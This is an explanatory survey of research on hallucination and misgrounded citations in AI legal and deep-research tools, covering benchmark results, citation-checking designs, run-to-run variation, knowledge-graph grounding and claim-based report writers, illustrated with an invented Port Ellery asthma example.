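Lawyers have used curated databases for decades, and in 2023 the databases' publishers began adding language models. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said retrieval cut hallucinations to nearly zero.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims between March and May 2024. The Stanford-led team registered 202 questions in advance so that they couldn't pick ones the tools had failed. The questions covered general legal research, rules that differ by place or date, false premises, and simple facts about cases. People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. A second person graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the first grader 85 percent of the time.

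An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or was "misgrounded", meaning it cited a source that did not support its claim. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| Tool | What it searched | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | Cases, statutes and commentary | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Cases, statutes and editorial notes | 42% | 25% | 33% |
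| Ask Practical Law AI | About 90,000 practice resources | 19% | 62% | Over 17% |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a database. Ask Practical Law AI had the narrowest collection and left most questions without a complete answer, which makes its low hallucination rate misleading. Nearly half of the answers it did complete contained a hallucination. Westlaw's rate may be higher partly because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single error was enough to fail an answer.

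The misgrounded answers are particularly relevant to logical hallucination. One answer from Lexis+ AI stated that Missouri law made unauthorised camping on state land a misdemeanour and cited *Byrd v. State*. The case is real and the opinion describes that law, but the court struck the law down in the same opinion. The citation would pass a link check and a topic check, and it might pass a check that compared the claim with only the paragraph describing the law.

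In other answers, Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what a court had decided, or presented a defendant's failed argument as the ruling. Courts routinely describe arguments they are about to reject. To use a passage correctly, a model has to work out whose position it describes and whether a later decision has changed the rule. A curated database can contain all of this information, but the model may still fail to combine it.

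LexisNexis disputed the results. Its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, said in Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* that the researchers hadn't contacted the company and that its own data suggested a much lower rate. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Magesh and colleagues accept that the links led to real documents, but they count citing a real document for the wrong proposition as a hallucination.

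Other critics objected that the first version of the study compared Lexis+ AI with Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, a more limited product. According to TaxProf Blog's *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates On Westlaw AI*, the researchers responded by adding Thomson Reuters' main research tool. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a summary of the updated study, gives that tool's hallucination rate as over 34 percent, twice the rate for Lexis+ AI.

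These figures are now mainly of historical interest. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the study appears to have tested older versions of the products. Westlaw's tool seems to have run on GPT-4, and models have become far better at finding answers since then. The study also tested tools that answered questions in a chat window, so its error rates don't apply to the publishers' deep-research products. Those need their own tests, with graders who read the cited cases, because a higher score on search puzzles would not show that a tool can distinguish a court's ruling from an argument the court rejected.

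### Why scholarly tools rarely invent references

Tools such as Elicit, Undermind and SciSpace search an index of academic papers instead of the open web. Tay, in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, written in August 2025, explains how such a tool can almost rule out invented references:

1. The database gives every passage an identification number.
2. The model receives the retrieved passages with their numbers, and cites a passage by writing only its number.
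3. An ordinary program looks up the number and inserts the full reference.
4. If the number doesn't match any retrieved passage, the program flags it.

The model never writes an author's name or a title, so it can't make one up. Tay suspects that many of the best tools use a check of this kind, though their makers don't describe their methods in full. A general agent has a harder task because it can't tell in advance whether a web address exists. It can test addresses afterwards, as the urlhealth tool described earlier does.

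Suppose the Port Ellery transport report is passage 17 and the hospital bulletin is passage 18. If the model cites passage 71, which the search did not return, the program catches the error. If the model cites passage 17 for the asthma figure, the program inserts a correctly formatted reference to the wrong document. If it cites both passages for the claim that the zone reduced asthma, both references will be accurate but the conclusion will still be unsupported. The program therefore turns some detectable errors into references that look correct, and it does not check whether the conclusion follows from the passages.

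Tay estimated from published studies that sources supported about 80 percent of cited claims in the best deep-research tools. That estimate now looks too low, because Ai2 ScholarQA's citation precision was 92.4 percent in the tests by Shao and colleagues described earlier. At that rate, a reader of a report with 100 citations would still have to find about eight bad ones, all pointing to real papers.

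### What a fixed collection cannot supply

A fixed collection starts to go out of date as soon as someone assembles it. The Wikipedia collection that Vuong and colleagues used is a snapshot from 1 November 2023, so an agent limited to it can't learn about anything after that date. Suppose the Port Ellery hospital published its 18 percent figure as provisional and later corrected it to 11 percent. An agent whose collection contains only the first bulletin could quote the outdated figure accurately, cite it properly and pass an entailment check. The remedy is to state the collection's date in the report, or to let the agent check the web for changes.

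Collections also have gaps. Tay notes that the index behind several scholarly tools has poor coverage of books, which matters much more in history than in chemistry. This problem is largely hidden in BrowseComp-Plus because Chen and colleagues kept only the questions for which they could find complete evidence. The ClimbMix benchmark also includes only questions for which the collection supported every step, 57 in total. An ordinary user may ask about something the collection doesn't cover.

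A missing document can easily lead to a logical hallucination. If the Port Ellery collection contains no study of cities without a zone, an agent might conclude that asthma fell only in Port Ellery. Every document it read could be accurate, but the inference relies on an unstated assumption that the collection is complete. That assumption may be reasonable for an official register of court decisions, but it rarely is for research papers. A careful agent would write that it found nothing in the collection comparing Port Ellery with other cities.

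Expanding the collection helps with gaps but makes searching harder. Chen and colleagues added general web documents to BrowseComp-Plus, bringing the total to 9.8 million. The stronger search tool's accuracy with Qwen3-32B fell from 10.4 to 7.1 percent, while BM25's rose from 3.5 to 5.4 percent. Because the stronger tool stayed ahead, they conclude that the original collection is large enough. But that tool's lead shrank from about seven points to less than two, and both agents tested were weak, so the result may not apply to better ones.

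Searching a fixed collection also doesn't ensure correct inferences. A model can retrieve every fact it needs and still combine them wrongly, as in the composition failures described earlier.

### Variation between runs

An agent can also reach different conclusions from the same sources on different days. Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues measured this in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents* (2026) by running an agent ten times on each question. They finished within 50 hours and used a search service designed to return the same results for the same query, so changes on the web should have had little effect.

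Each pair of runs was compared on its answers, findings and citations. A score of 0 means the two runs were identical, and 1 means they had nothing in common. Two reports that each have four findings and share two of them would score 0.5 on findings. For answers, the average score is the share of pairs that disagree.

The first experiment used 20 questions. Zhai and colleagues made the model as predictable as they could, then added randomness to one task at a time: writing queries, summarising results or drawing conclusions. On average, randomness in drawing conclusions changed the reports the most.

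Runs also disagreed more when the randomness came earlier. With a moderate amount in the first step, pairs of runs disagreed about the answer 51 percent of the time, averaged over the three tasks, compared with 32 percent when the same amount was in the third step. This is better evidence than DeepHalluBench's error chains that early choices affect later ones, because Zhai and colleagues deliberately changed the early step. However, accuracy was 44 percent with early randomness and 37 percent with late randomness, so the experiment doesn't show that early differences make answers worse.

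Findings also varied more than citations, with average scores of 0.76 for findings and 0.44 for citations. The agent seems to have often cited the same pages but drawn different findings from them. Some of the difference may come from the measurement, because a model had to decide whether two differently worded findings were the same, while a program could match web addresses exactly.

Zhai and colleagues then tried to reduce the variation on 20 harder questions, using a larger model. They made the agent write its summaries and conclusions in a format with fixed fields. They also had it propose several sets of search queries and keep only the queries that appeared in every set. If no query did, the agent used the first set.

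| Version | Correct answers | Variation in answers | Variation in findings | Variation in citations | Average variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 24% | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Fixed format | 36% | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Shared queries | 32% | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Both | 36% | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The reported 22 percent reduction from using both methods is a drop of 0.22 in the average score, or about 32 percent of the original variation. Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points, but 20 questions are too few to tell how much of that gain would hold elsewhere.

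Even with both methods, two runs gave different answers 38 percent of the time. A user who gets conflicting conclusions from two runs knows that at least one needs checking. Agreement is less informative, because an agent can repeat the same error. If it concluded in all ten runs that the Port Ellery zone had reduced asthma, its answers would get a perfect score of 0 even though every report contained the same logical hallucination.

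## Grounding in knowledge graphs and databases

An agent searching a document collection has to extract facts from prose, whereas a knowledge graph stores each fact as a separate record that a program can look up exactly. This makes it harder for a model to invent a figure, but the model can still write the wrong query or misinterpret the result. In the closest test on full research reports, adding a graph produced more supported citations but did not make them more accurate.

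### From a question to a query

A record in a knowledge graph usually has three parts: an entity, a relation, and a second entity or a value. An invented graph for Port Ellery might contain these:

| Entity | Relation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-emission zone | opened in | March 2021 |
| Hospital record A | year ending | March 2021 |
| Hospital record A | child asthma admissions | 500 |
| Hospital record B | year ending | March 2023 |
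| Hospital record B | child asthma admissions | 410 |

Suppose a user asks how many children the hospital admitted for asthma in the year before the zone opened. No single record contains the answer, so the search takes two steps:

1. Find when the zone opened. The answer is March 2021.
2. Find the hospital record for the year ending in March 2021, and read off its admissions. The answer is 500.

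A model can write both steps as one query in a language such as SPARQL or Cypher. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
FIND ?admissions WHERE
  low-emission zone    opened in                  ?date
  ?record              year ending                ?date
  ?record              child asthma admissions    ?admissions
```

The names with question marks are unknowns. The database looks for values that make all three lines true at once. Because *?date* appears in two lines, the opening date determines which hospital record the database picks. The same query always returns 500 unless someone changes the records.

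The model doesn't have to remember the figure, and a program can copy it into the answer together with the source of the record. That rules out a fabricated number and a misattributed one. Four other errors are still possible:

| Error | Port Ellery example | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong query | The query asks for the year starting in March 2021. | A real figure for the wrong year |
| Wrong entity | The query uses the city's lorry ban, which began in 2019. | A real figure for the wrong year |
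| Missing record | The hospital never reported the year ending in March 2021. | Nothing, which the agent may report as no admissions |
| Wrong reading | The database correctly returns 500 and 410. | "The zone prevented 90 admissions." |

The last error is a logical hallucination, which even an exact query can't prevent.

### Graphs that people have curated

A graph's reliability depends heavily on who built it. Experts or institutions assemble a curated graph before anyone asks a question, and other people can inspect and correct it. An agent can also build its own graph by extracting records from web pages as it reads, so the graph may contain the agent's own misreadings. A curated Port Ellery graph would link the zone to the fall in admissions only if an editor had decided to add the link. An agent that had read a carelessly written news article might add it on its own, and later queries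 would return it as a fact.

Google's DataGemma models, released in 2024, were an early attempt to ground answers in curated data. They drew on Data Commons, a public collection of official statistics. In one version, the model wrote a query next to each statistic in its answer so that a program could fetch the recorded value.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani, 2026) is a newer test covering five models and five graphs: DrugBank (drugs), NeuroSynth (links between psychological terms and brain regions), Cognitive Atlas (mental processes), BrainMap (brain-imaging studies) and GDPKG-LLM (genes, diseases and drug responses). GDPKG-LLM is only partly curated, because its makers used a language model to build it.

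The benchmark has 150 questions. Fifty need one step, 70 need several, and 30 require the model to combine different parts of the graphs. In one condition, the model wrote a query, a program ran it, and the system composed an answer from the result. In the other, the model answered from memory. The two accuracy columns below are averages over all 150 questions, calculated from the published figures for each question type.

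| Model | Valid query | Query returned the right records | Correct with graphs | Correct from memory | Hallucinated from memory | Seconds, memory → graphs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 91% | 89.7% | 83.6% | 7% | 1.2 → 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 92% | 86% | 77.6% | 74.1% | 15% | 1.4 → 1.8 |
| Llama 3 | 87% | 72% | 65.0% | 64.4% | 22% | 0.3 → 0.4 |
| Qwen | 85% | 70% | 63.5% | 62.9% | 18% | 0.4 → 0.5 |
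| BioGPT | 89% | 63% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 30% | 0.35 → 0.45 |

Sarabadani and colleagues report that every model hallucinated less with the graphs, but they publish hallucination rates only for answers from memory, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Some of it probably follows from their definition, which counts an answer as a hallucination if it contains a claim that is missing from the graph. A true answer would count as a hallucination if the graph lacked one of its claims, and an answer copied from the graph would almost never count as one, even if it answered the wrong question.

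Accuracy is therefore more informative, and it improved much less. The graphs added about six percentage points for GPT-5.1, about four for Gemini and BioGPT, and less than one for Llama and Qwen. On the 30 hardest questions, Llama and Qwen did slightly worse with the graphs.

Wrong queries explain much of this. BioGPT wrote a valid query for 89 percent of questions, but the query returned the right records for only 63 percent, a gap of 26 points. The gap was only five points for GPT-5.1. Valid queries that return the wrong records are harder to catch automatically than syntax errors because they run without an error message.

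There is also a gap between fetching the right records and giving the right answer. Gemini's queries returned the right records for 86 percent of questions, but its answers were correct for about 78 percent. In at least 8 percent of cases, then, the system had the right records and still gave an answer that didn't match. (Some of these may be differences in wording, because the test required an exact match.)

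The figures are rough. Several can't come from a single run, since 95 percent of 50 questions is 47.5. They may be averages over repeated runs. Querying a graph added only 0.1 to 0.4 seconds per question, far less than another round of web search, but this excludes the work of building and maintaining the graphs.

These are question-answering tasks with short answers, and none required a long report that draws conclusions from many results. The comparison is also with a model that has no sources, so it is good evidence that a strong model benefits from looking things up, but it doesn't test whether a graph is better than the open web.

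### A graph built during the research

DualGraph, the agent presented in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, writes full reports from the open web while building a graph that starts empty. After each round of searching, a model extracts entities and relations from the retrieved text, merges duplicates, and labels each relation with the identifiers of the passages that support it. A second structure holds the report's outline.

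The agent uses the graph to decide what to search for next. It looks for more evidence for poorly supported relations and explores pairs of entities that have no link yet but probably should, for instance because their meanings are similar or a link would connect two separate clusters. In one example, a user asks about the investment philosophies of Duan Yongping, Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger. The graph has no link between Duan and the idea of opportunity cost, so the agent searches for one. An agent with only an outline keeps reading about Duan's philosophy in general and misses this link.

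The study tested the graph's contribution by running the same agent with and without it on DeepResearch Bench. Both versions started from the same outline and first set of search results. Citation accuracy here means citation precision, with each source checked individually. The last column is an estimate based on the two columns before it.

| Version | Report quality (RACE) | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report | Other citations per report |
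| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, no graph | 49.2 | 60.0% | 63.0 | About 42 |
| GPT-4.1, with graph | 51.5 | 56.2% | 76.3 | About 59 |
| GPT-5, no graph | 51.2 | 61.2% | 66.1 | About 42 |
| GPT-5, with graph | 53.1 | 57.6% | 79.7 | About 59 |

With GPT-5, the graph added about 14 supported citations to each report and about 17 that failed the check. Many of these failures probably come from the flaw in single-source checks described earlier. In 20 cases, the study judged all the sources for each claim together, and accuracy was 90.5 percent with the graph and 90.4 percent without it.

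This is a mixed result for the hypothesis that structured sources reduce faulty conclusions. The graph helped the agent find and use more evidence, which matters to a reader who wants a thorough report, but it didn't make individual claims more trustworthy. If about 90 percent of claims pass with or without the graph, a report with more claims also has more that fail.

This result is unsurprising because DualGraph's writer works from the passages attached to each section of the outline and doesn't query the graph for an answer. Nothing stops it from writing that the Port Ellery zone reduced asthma when the passages contain only two trends. DualGraph is therefore a fair test of using a graph to plan searches, but not of using one to restrict conclusions.

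The hypothesis also predicted less searching. DualGraph stopped sooner, after an average of 3.2 rounds instead of 3.9, but did more in each round. On 20 of the questions, it used 2.49 million tokens per report with the graph and 1.80 million without it, and took about 37 minutes instead of 31. Searching the web and reading pages accounted for 366,000 of the extra tokens, and maintaining the graph accounted for 224,000.

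An agent can also add bad inferences to the graph it builds. The study examined 6,014 relations extracted in the first round and found that 2.4 percent were faulty. Most of these were loosely related to the evidence but not stated in it. A few had the meaning subtly wrong, including one that reversed cause and effect. The agent recorded that misrepresentation of LGBTQ+ people in the media worsens legal barriers for transgender people, when the misrepresentation results from those barriers. DualGraph corrected the relation after finding new evidence.

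The error rate is low, and only seven faulty relations influenced a search before the agent corrected them. Still, the first round alone averaged more than one faulty relation per report. If a system answered directly from its graph, a reversed causal relation would appear in the answer as a logical hallucination with a cited source.

### How many questions repay the building

Extracting a graph from text is slow, so it is worthwhile only if people reuse the graph. In *SymbolLKG*, Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) timed a system that builds a graph of entities, relations and logical rules. Building a graph from the 8 to 10 paragraphs supplied with each question took 155 to 494 seconds, and producing an answer then took about 10 seconds. They point out that the graph has to be built only once for a fixed set of documents.

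Suppose building the graph takes *B* seconds, an answer takes *g* seconds with the graph, and an answer takes *w* seconds without it. The graph has repaid its cost after *N* questions, where:

*N* = *B* / (*w* − *g*)

Fan and colleagues don't report how long an answer takes without a graph, so the result depends on what the graph replaces. The table assumes 10 seconds per answer with the graph. The two longer times come from the earlier example of an agent making 12 searches, three at a time or one at a time.

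| Time per answer without a graph | Questions needed, fastest build (155 s) | Questions needed, slowest build (494 s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds or less | Never repaid | Never repaid |
| 20 seconds | 16 | 50 |
| 62 seconds (parallel searches) | 3 | 10 |
| 166 seconds (one search at a time) | 1 | 4 |

The figure of three to ten questions applies only if they are all about the same 8 to 10 paragraphs, and a useful collection is much larger. If the time grows in proportion to the text, building a graph from 10,000 paragraphs would take 44 to 110 hours at the average speeds in the study. Compared with a 62-second search, the graph would have to answer about 3,100 to 7,600 questions to save as much time as it took to build. Processing many paragraphs in parallel would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the number of tokens.

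A hospital or a law firm might easily ask that many questions of one archive, but for a single research report, building a graph just to answer faster makes little sense. Using a curated graph such as DrugBank is easier to justify because others have already done most of the work.

The 10-second answers come from a language model that reads the relevant part of the graph alongside the original paragraphs, and nothing verifies its conclusions. SymbolLKG can verify conclusions through a separate procedure, which Fan and colleagues tested on logic problems. A model translates the graph's rules and facts into code, and a solver, a program that derives only what strictly follows from them, works out the answer. This took 93 seconds per problem on average, after 29 seconds spent building the graph, so reusing the graph would save only about a quarter of the total time.

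The solver is still the most direct remedy for logical hallucination in any of these systems, because it checks the inference itself. SymbolLKG averaged 78.7 percent on five sets of logic problems, compared with 69.6 percent for a model that reasoned step by step in ordinary language. But its advantage was less than one point on FOLIO, which has complex statements in natural language, and an older system that also used solvers did better there.

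The weak point is the translation. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a solver guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises, not that they are true. If the model had extracted the rule "less diesel traffic means fewer asthma admissions" from a newspaper column about Port Ellery, the solver's proof that the zone reduced admissions would be valid. But the faulty step would now be a stated premise, which is much easier for a reader to find and challenge than a step missing from prose.

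### Straying from the graph's logic

Most systems have no solver and let a language model choose a path through the graph. In *Last Layer Logits to Logic*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a failure they call logic drift, in which the model follows either a path that doesn't exist in the graph or a real path that doesn't answer the question.

One question asks which currency would be most useful where the newspaper *Akher Saa* circulated in 2013. The correct path has two steps. The newspaper circulated in Egypt, and Egypt uses the Egyptian pound. One model instead started from the newspaper's language, Arabic, and suggested the currencies of several Arabic-speaking countries. An agent-based method answered "South Sudanese pound" by relying on a link from "Arab" to that currency, but the graph contains no such link.

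Their remedy works while the model is writing. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the method changes these scores in two ways:

- Filtering: a program lists the paths within two steps of the entity in the question and blocks any token that would leave them.
- Strengthening: the model also runs with the most relevant path hidden, and the method boosts the tokens whose scores depended on seeing it.

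The method improved a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The share of questions whose top answer was correct rose from 57.6 to 95.4 percent on WebQSP, a set of fairly simple questions, and from 59.7 to 80.8 percent on the harder ComplexWebQuestions. Filtering contributed more on WebQSP and strengthening more on ComplexWebQuestions, presumably because complex questions have more paths that exist in the graph but lead to wrong answers.

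A measure that also penalises wrong extra answers rose much less, from 56.8 to 63.3 on the first set and from 38.0 to 45.0 on the second. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method still proposes some incorrect paths along with the correct one. The method also requires control over the model's token scores, which providers of commercial models rarely allow.

Blocking nonexistent answers still leaves many errors on its own. In *KG-Guard*, Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) used a system that had to either name entities from the part of the graph it had retrieved or decline to answer. On three test sets, 46 to 63 percent of its responses were wrong. In some cases, the retrieved part didn't contain the right entity, so the system should have declined.

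Sawczyn and colleagues trained a small network to detect these errors. It uses the connections between each proposed answer and the entities in the question to flag suspicious answers, and the main model then tries again. This raised F1, a 100-point measure that combines accuracy and completeness, by 13.0 to 14.5 points. But the detector has to be trained on labelled mistakes, and the team trained a separate one for each system it tested. That is practical for a company with one product and many users, but less so for an agent that covers a new subject in every report.

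### Misreading a graph written out as text

Language models read sequences of tokens, so a system usually has to write out the relevant part of a graph as a list of short statements. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether models read such lists correctly. They gave Llama 2 7B up to 20 statements for each question about films, always including the ones that contained the answer, so any error had to come from reading or reasoning.

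They sorted the responses into four groups according to what was happening inside the model. Error rates across the groups ranged from 5 to 22 percent for one-step questions and from 15 to 54 percent for two-step questions. When the statements came from tables instead, 81 to 88 percent of answers were wrong in every group. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is small, so current models would do far better. The increase in errors from one step to two is more likely to carry over to them, since the newer models in the biomedical benchmark also did worse on questions with several steps.

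Two internal measurements suggest a cause for the errors. The first was how much of the model's attention went to the shortest path between the question and the answer, and the second was how closely its internal representation of the answer matched the supporting statements. In all three tests, the group with the highest error rate had a poor match. Li, Han and colleagues interpret this as the model falling back on what it learned in training. However, the link is weak for any single answer, with a correlation of only 0.15 on the one-step questions.

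A detector that combines the two measurements outperformed six existing methods. With Llama 2, it caught 52 percent of the wrong answers, and 56 percent of its warnings were right. But the measurements, as defined, start from the path to the correct answer, which an agent working on a real question doesn't know. These results therefore probably overstate how well the detector would work in practice.

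A simpler precaution is to give the model less to read. If a query returns only the number 500, the model can't confuse it with 19 other statements. This works for lookups, but to explain why admissions fell, the model needs many records at once.

### What a missing record means

Even the best graph leaves things out, so an agent has to decide what to do with a claim that the graph neither supports nor contradicts. Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, prove that no fixed rule can get every such case right. Two versions of Port Ellery illustrate the argument. The zone reduced asthma in the first and had no effect in the second, but nobody recorded the answer in either city, so both have the same graph. A rule that uses only the graph must make the same decision in both. If it accepts the claim, it is wrong in the second city, and if it rejects the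 claim, it is wrong in the first. A better model or a longer search of the same graph can't help, because the graph doesn't contain the necessary information.

They distinguish four situations:

| Status | Meaning | Port Ellery example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | The graph contains reliable evidence for the claim. | The zone opened in March 2021. |
| Contradicted | The graph contains reliable evidence against it. | The zone opened in 2019. |
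| Unsupported | The graph contains neither. | The hospital treated more adults for asthma in 2022. |
| Out of schema | The graph has no way to express the claim. | The zone reduced admissions, in a graph with no relation for causes. |

A database returns the same empty result whether a record is missing or the event never happened, so agents can easily mistake an unsupported claim for a contradicted one. An agent that finds no causal link in the database might then write that the zone had no effect on asthma, which is as much a logical hallucination as claiming that it did.

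One remedy makes unsupported claims less likely without ruling them out. Li and Song multiply the probability the model gives to each candidate answer by *e*^(−*λE*), where *E* measures how poorly the graph supports the answer and *λ* sets how much the graph counts, then rescale the results to add up to 100 percent. Suppose a model gives 60 percent to an unsupported answer, with *E* = 1, and 40 percent to a supported one, with *E* = 0. The unsupported answer falls to 36 percent if *λ* is 1, and to 1 percent if *λ* is 5. A high *λ* makes sense for an official register that should be complete, and a low one for a graph assembled from a few web pages.

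The other remedy is to search again, verify the claim elsewhere or decline to answer. Li and Song offer a theory but no experiments, so it is unknown how much either remedy would help. The DeepHalluBench results described earlier suggest that declining at the right moments is difficult.

The impossibility proof applies to rules that sort claims into true and false, but the writer of a cited report has an easier task and only has to state what the sources support. For Port Ellery, the agent could write that admissions fell by 18 percent after the zone opened and that the graph has no information about the cause, which would be correct in both versions of the city.

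## Writing reports from a record of claims and evidence

A knowledge graph restricts an agent to facts already recorded in it. An agent can instead search the open web and organise what it finds into a record of claims, each linked to its source, before a writer turns the record into a report. In the most relevant experiment, this made unsupported claims several times rarer. It is less clear whether this method prevents faulty conclusions, because a writer can draw one from a record that contains no errors.

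### From page to report in ClaimWriter

ClaimWriter is a report writer that can replace the last stage of an existing deep-research agent. Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, describes three steps:

1. ClaimWriter extracts facts from the agent's sources and keeps each fact linked to its source.
2. It derives an outline from the user's question and maps the facts to the outline.
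3. It drafts each section from the linked claims.

On the Port Ellery question, the hospital's asthma figure might move through these steps as follows:

| Stage | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Hospital bulletin | "Provisional figures put child asthma admissions at 410 in the year to March 2023, down from 500 two years earlier." |
| Extracted fact | Child asthma admissions fell from 500 to 410 in two years (provisional). Source: hospital bulletin. |
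| Place in the outline | "Changes in children's health" |
| Finished report | "Child asthma admissions fell by 18 percent in two years, according to provisional figures (hospital bulletin)." |

In the three open-source systems described earlier, the same figure could pass through several rewrites, any of which could drop the link or the word "provisional". ClaimWriter attaches the source at the first step, so the writer doesn't have to work out later where a fact came from. Starting the outline from the question can also expose gaps. If the outline has a section on other possible causes and no facts map to it, the agent has a clear reason to search again or report that it found nothing.

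This design relies heavily on the extraction step. If that step leaves out "provisional", a writer that sees only the extracted facts can't restore it. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) found a related problem in the notes that agents keep between sessions. When a stronger model wrote the notes, ordinary summaries preserved much more of what a later session needed, and the score on arithmetic problems rose from 0.38 to 0.88. But a tool that extracts facts into separate notes did worse with the stronger model. The only remedy that worked throughout was keeping the original source and checking against it. The comparison used only eight problems and didn't involve reports, but it is a good reason to store the original passage next to each extracted fact.

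### What ClaimProbe measures

Wu also presents ClaimProbe, an audit that splits a report into claims and compares them with the evidence the agent retrieved. It has four measures:

- Hallucination: the retrieved evidence doesn't support the claim.
- Misattribution: the report credits a claim to the wrong source.
- Citation hygiene: broadly, whether the citations themselves are in order.
- Necessary-fact recall: the share of the facts needed for a good answer that the report includes.

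The recall measure is particularly useful because it can detect what the writer left out. Most of the checks described so far miss omissions because they start from the sentences in a report. If the writer omitted the fall in asthma admissions in cities without a zone, every remaining sentence about Port Ellery could still be accurate and correctly cited.

Using ClaimProbe, Wu found that strong deep-research systems can omit key evidence and misattribute claims even when their scores on rubrics (lists of criteria for judging a report) stay the same.

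### Replacing only the writer

The main experiment put ClaimWriter into three existing deep-research systems and left everything before the writing stage unchanged. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and necessary-fact recall rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. Because the research was the same, better searching can't explain the improvement. This fits Hirsch and colleagues' finding that orchestrators introduced most of the errors in finished reports.

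A factor of 2.6 means that about 62 percent of the hallucinations disappear, and a factor of 4.5 means that about 78 percent do. How much this helps a reader depends on the starting rate:

| Hallucinations per 100 claims with the old writer | With ClaimWriter |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 7 to 12 |
| 20 | 4 to 8 |
| 5 | 1 to 2 |

Recall can't exceed 100 percent, which limits how much it can rise. A report that included half of the necessary facts would include 60 to 85 percent after the same improvement, but one that started at 90 percent couldn't improve by even the smaller factor.

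A hallucination rate can also fall because a writer adds safe claims. If 20 of a report's 100 claims are hallucinations, adding 50 sound claims lowers the rate from 20 to about 13 percent without removing any errors. Lowering it by a factor of 2.6 this way would take 160 extra sound claims, so padding is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

The experiment doesn't identify which part of ClaimWriter helped. Going back to the sources may matter more than the outline or the claim record. Citation precision also seemed to improve when Hirsch and colleagues replaced the researcher's notes in AI-Q with raw snippets, without any claim record. Giving the old writers ClaimWriter's extracted facts, without the rest of its process, would help separate these explanations.

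Overall report quality stayed largely the same, which is reassuring if the worry is that tying the writer to a list of facts would make reports dull or incomplete. But Wu's own audit found that rubric scores can miss serious omissions and misattributions, so a stable score is fairly weak evidence that nothing else went wrong.

The audit and the writer also come from the same study. ClaimWriter builds reports from source-linked claims, and ClaimProbe splits reports into claims and compares them with sources. A writer designed around claims could do better on this audit than on a different test, although nothing suggests that the audit is unfair. For example, short factual sentences are easier to split and match than a paragraph that weighs two studies against each other. The five-step check by Hirsch and colleagues would be a good independent test because it lets several passages jointly support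 a sentence.

### Updating a report when a source changes

A claim record is also useful after the report is finished. Suppose the Port Ellery hospital corrects its figure from an 18 percent fall to 11 percent. A program can use the record to find every claim linked to the bulletin and redraft only the sections that use them. Without the record, an agent has to search the prose for affected sentences or rewrite the whole report. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* found deep-research agents unreliable at revising their reports over several turns, so it helps to avoid a full rewrite.

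Wu tested this by changing sources and measuring how often the changed facts reached the revised report. ClaimWriter carried over the changes more often than the other update methods compared, and was also more cost-effective.

Suppose a report uses 20 sources of 8,000 tokens each, and ClaimWriter extracts 30 facts of 40 tokens from each source. At GPT-5's launch price, reading the sources would cost $0.20 and writing out the facts $0.24, for a total of $0.44 before drafting. If one source changes, extracting its facts again would cost about 2 cents, compared with $0.44 for all 20 sources. Redrafting the affected sections would cost extra.

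Conclusions are harder to update than facts. The original Port Ellery report might say that the percentage fall in admissions was more than half the fall in diesel traffic. That was true when admissions were down 18 percent and diesel traffic 30 percent, but it is false now that the admissions figure is 11 percent. The sentence contains neither figure, so a program that follows links from the bulletin will find it only if the record also links the conclusion to the facts behind it. The new report could keep this false sentence and still get a perfect score on a test of whether it includes the changed facts.

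### ADORE's limits on evidence

ClaimWriter organises evidence after the search has finished. ADORE, a system from the software company Atlassian, also uses its record to decide when to keep searching. *Orchestrating Specialized Agents for Trustworthy Enterprise RAG* (You, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this record, called the Memory Bank, as a graph that links claims to evidence. For each planned section, it holds the sources and excerpts the writer may use and a list of what the section must support.

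For Port Ellery, ADORE might first ask the user which ages and illnesses matter. It would then propose an editable plan with sections on traffic, asthma and other cities. After each round of searching, it checks whether every section has enough evidence. If the section on other cities has none, ADORE searches specifically for that evidence and revises the outline based on what it finds. It stops searching when the evidence covers the plan and the citations have stopped changing, then writes each section using only the evidence accepted for that section.

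The stopping rule is sensible in principle, because easy questions should need fewer rounds than hard ones and a fixed number suits neither. But the paper gives no threshold for "enough" evidence and doesn't explain what happens when the evidence doesn't exist. It also gives no figures for rounds, tokens or time, so readers can't tell whether the rule reduces any of them.

Evidence can also cover a topic without entailing the claim a report makes about it. Ten articles stating that asthma fell after the zone opened could easily satisfy a check for evidence about the zone's effect, although none of them shows that the zone caused the fall. ADORE's citation audit can't catch this, because it confirms only that the cited sources and quotations are in the Memory Bank.

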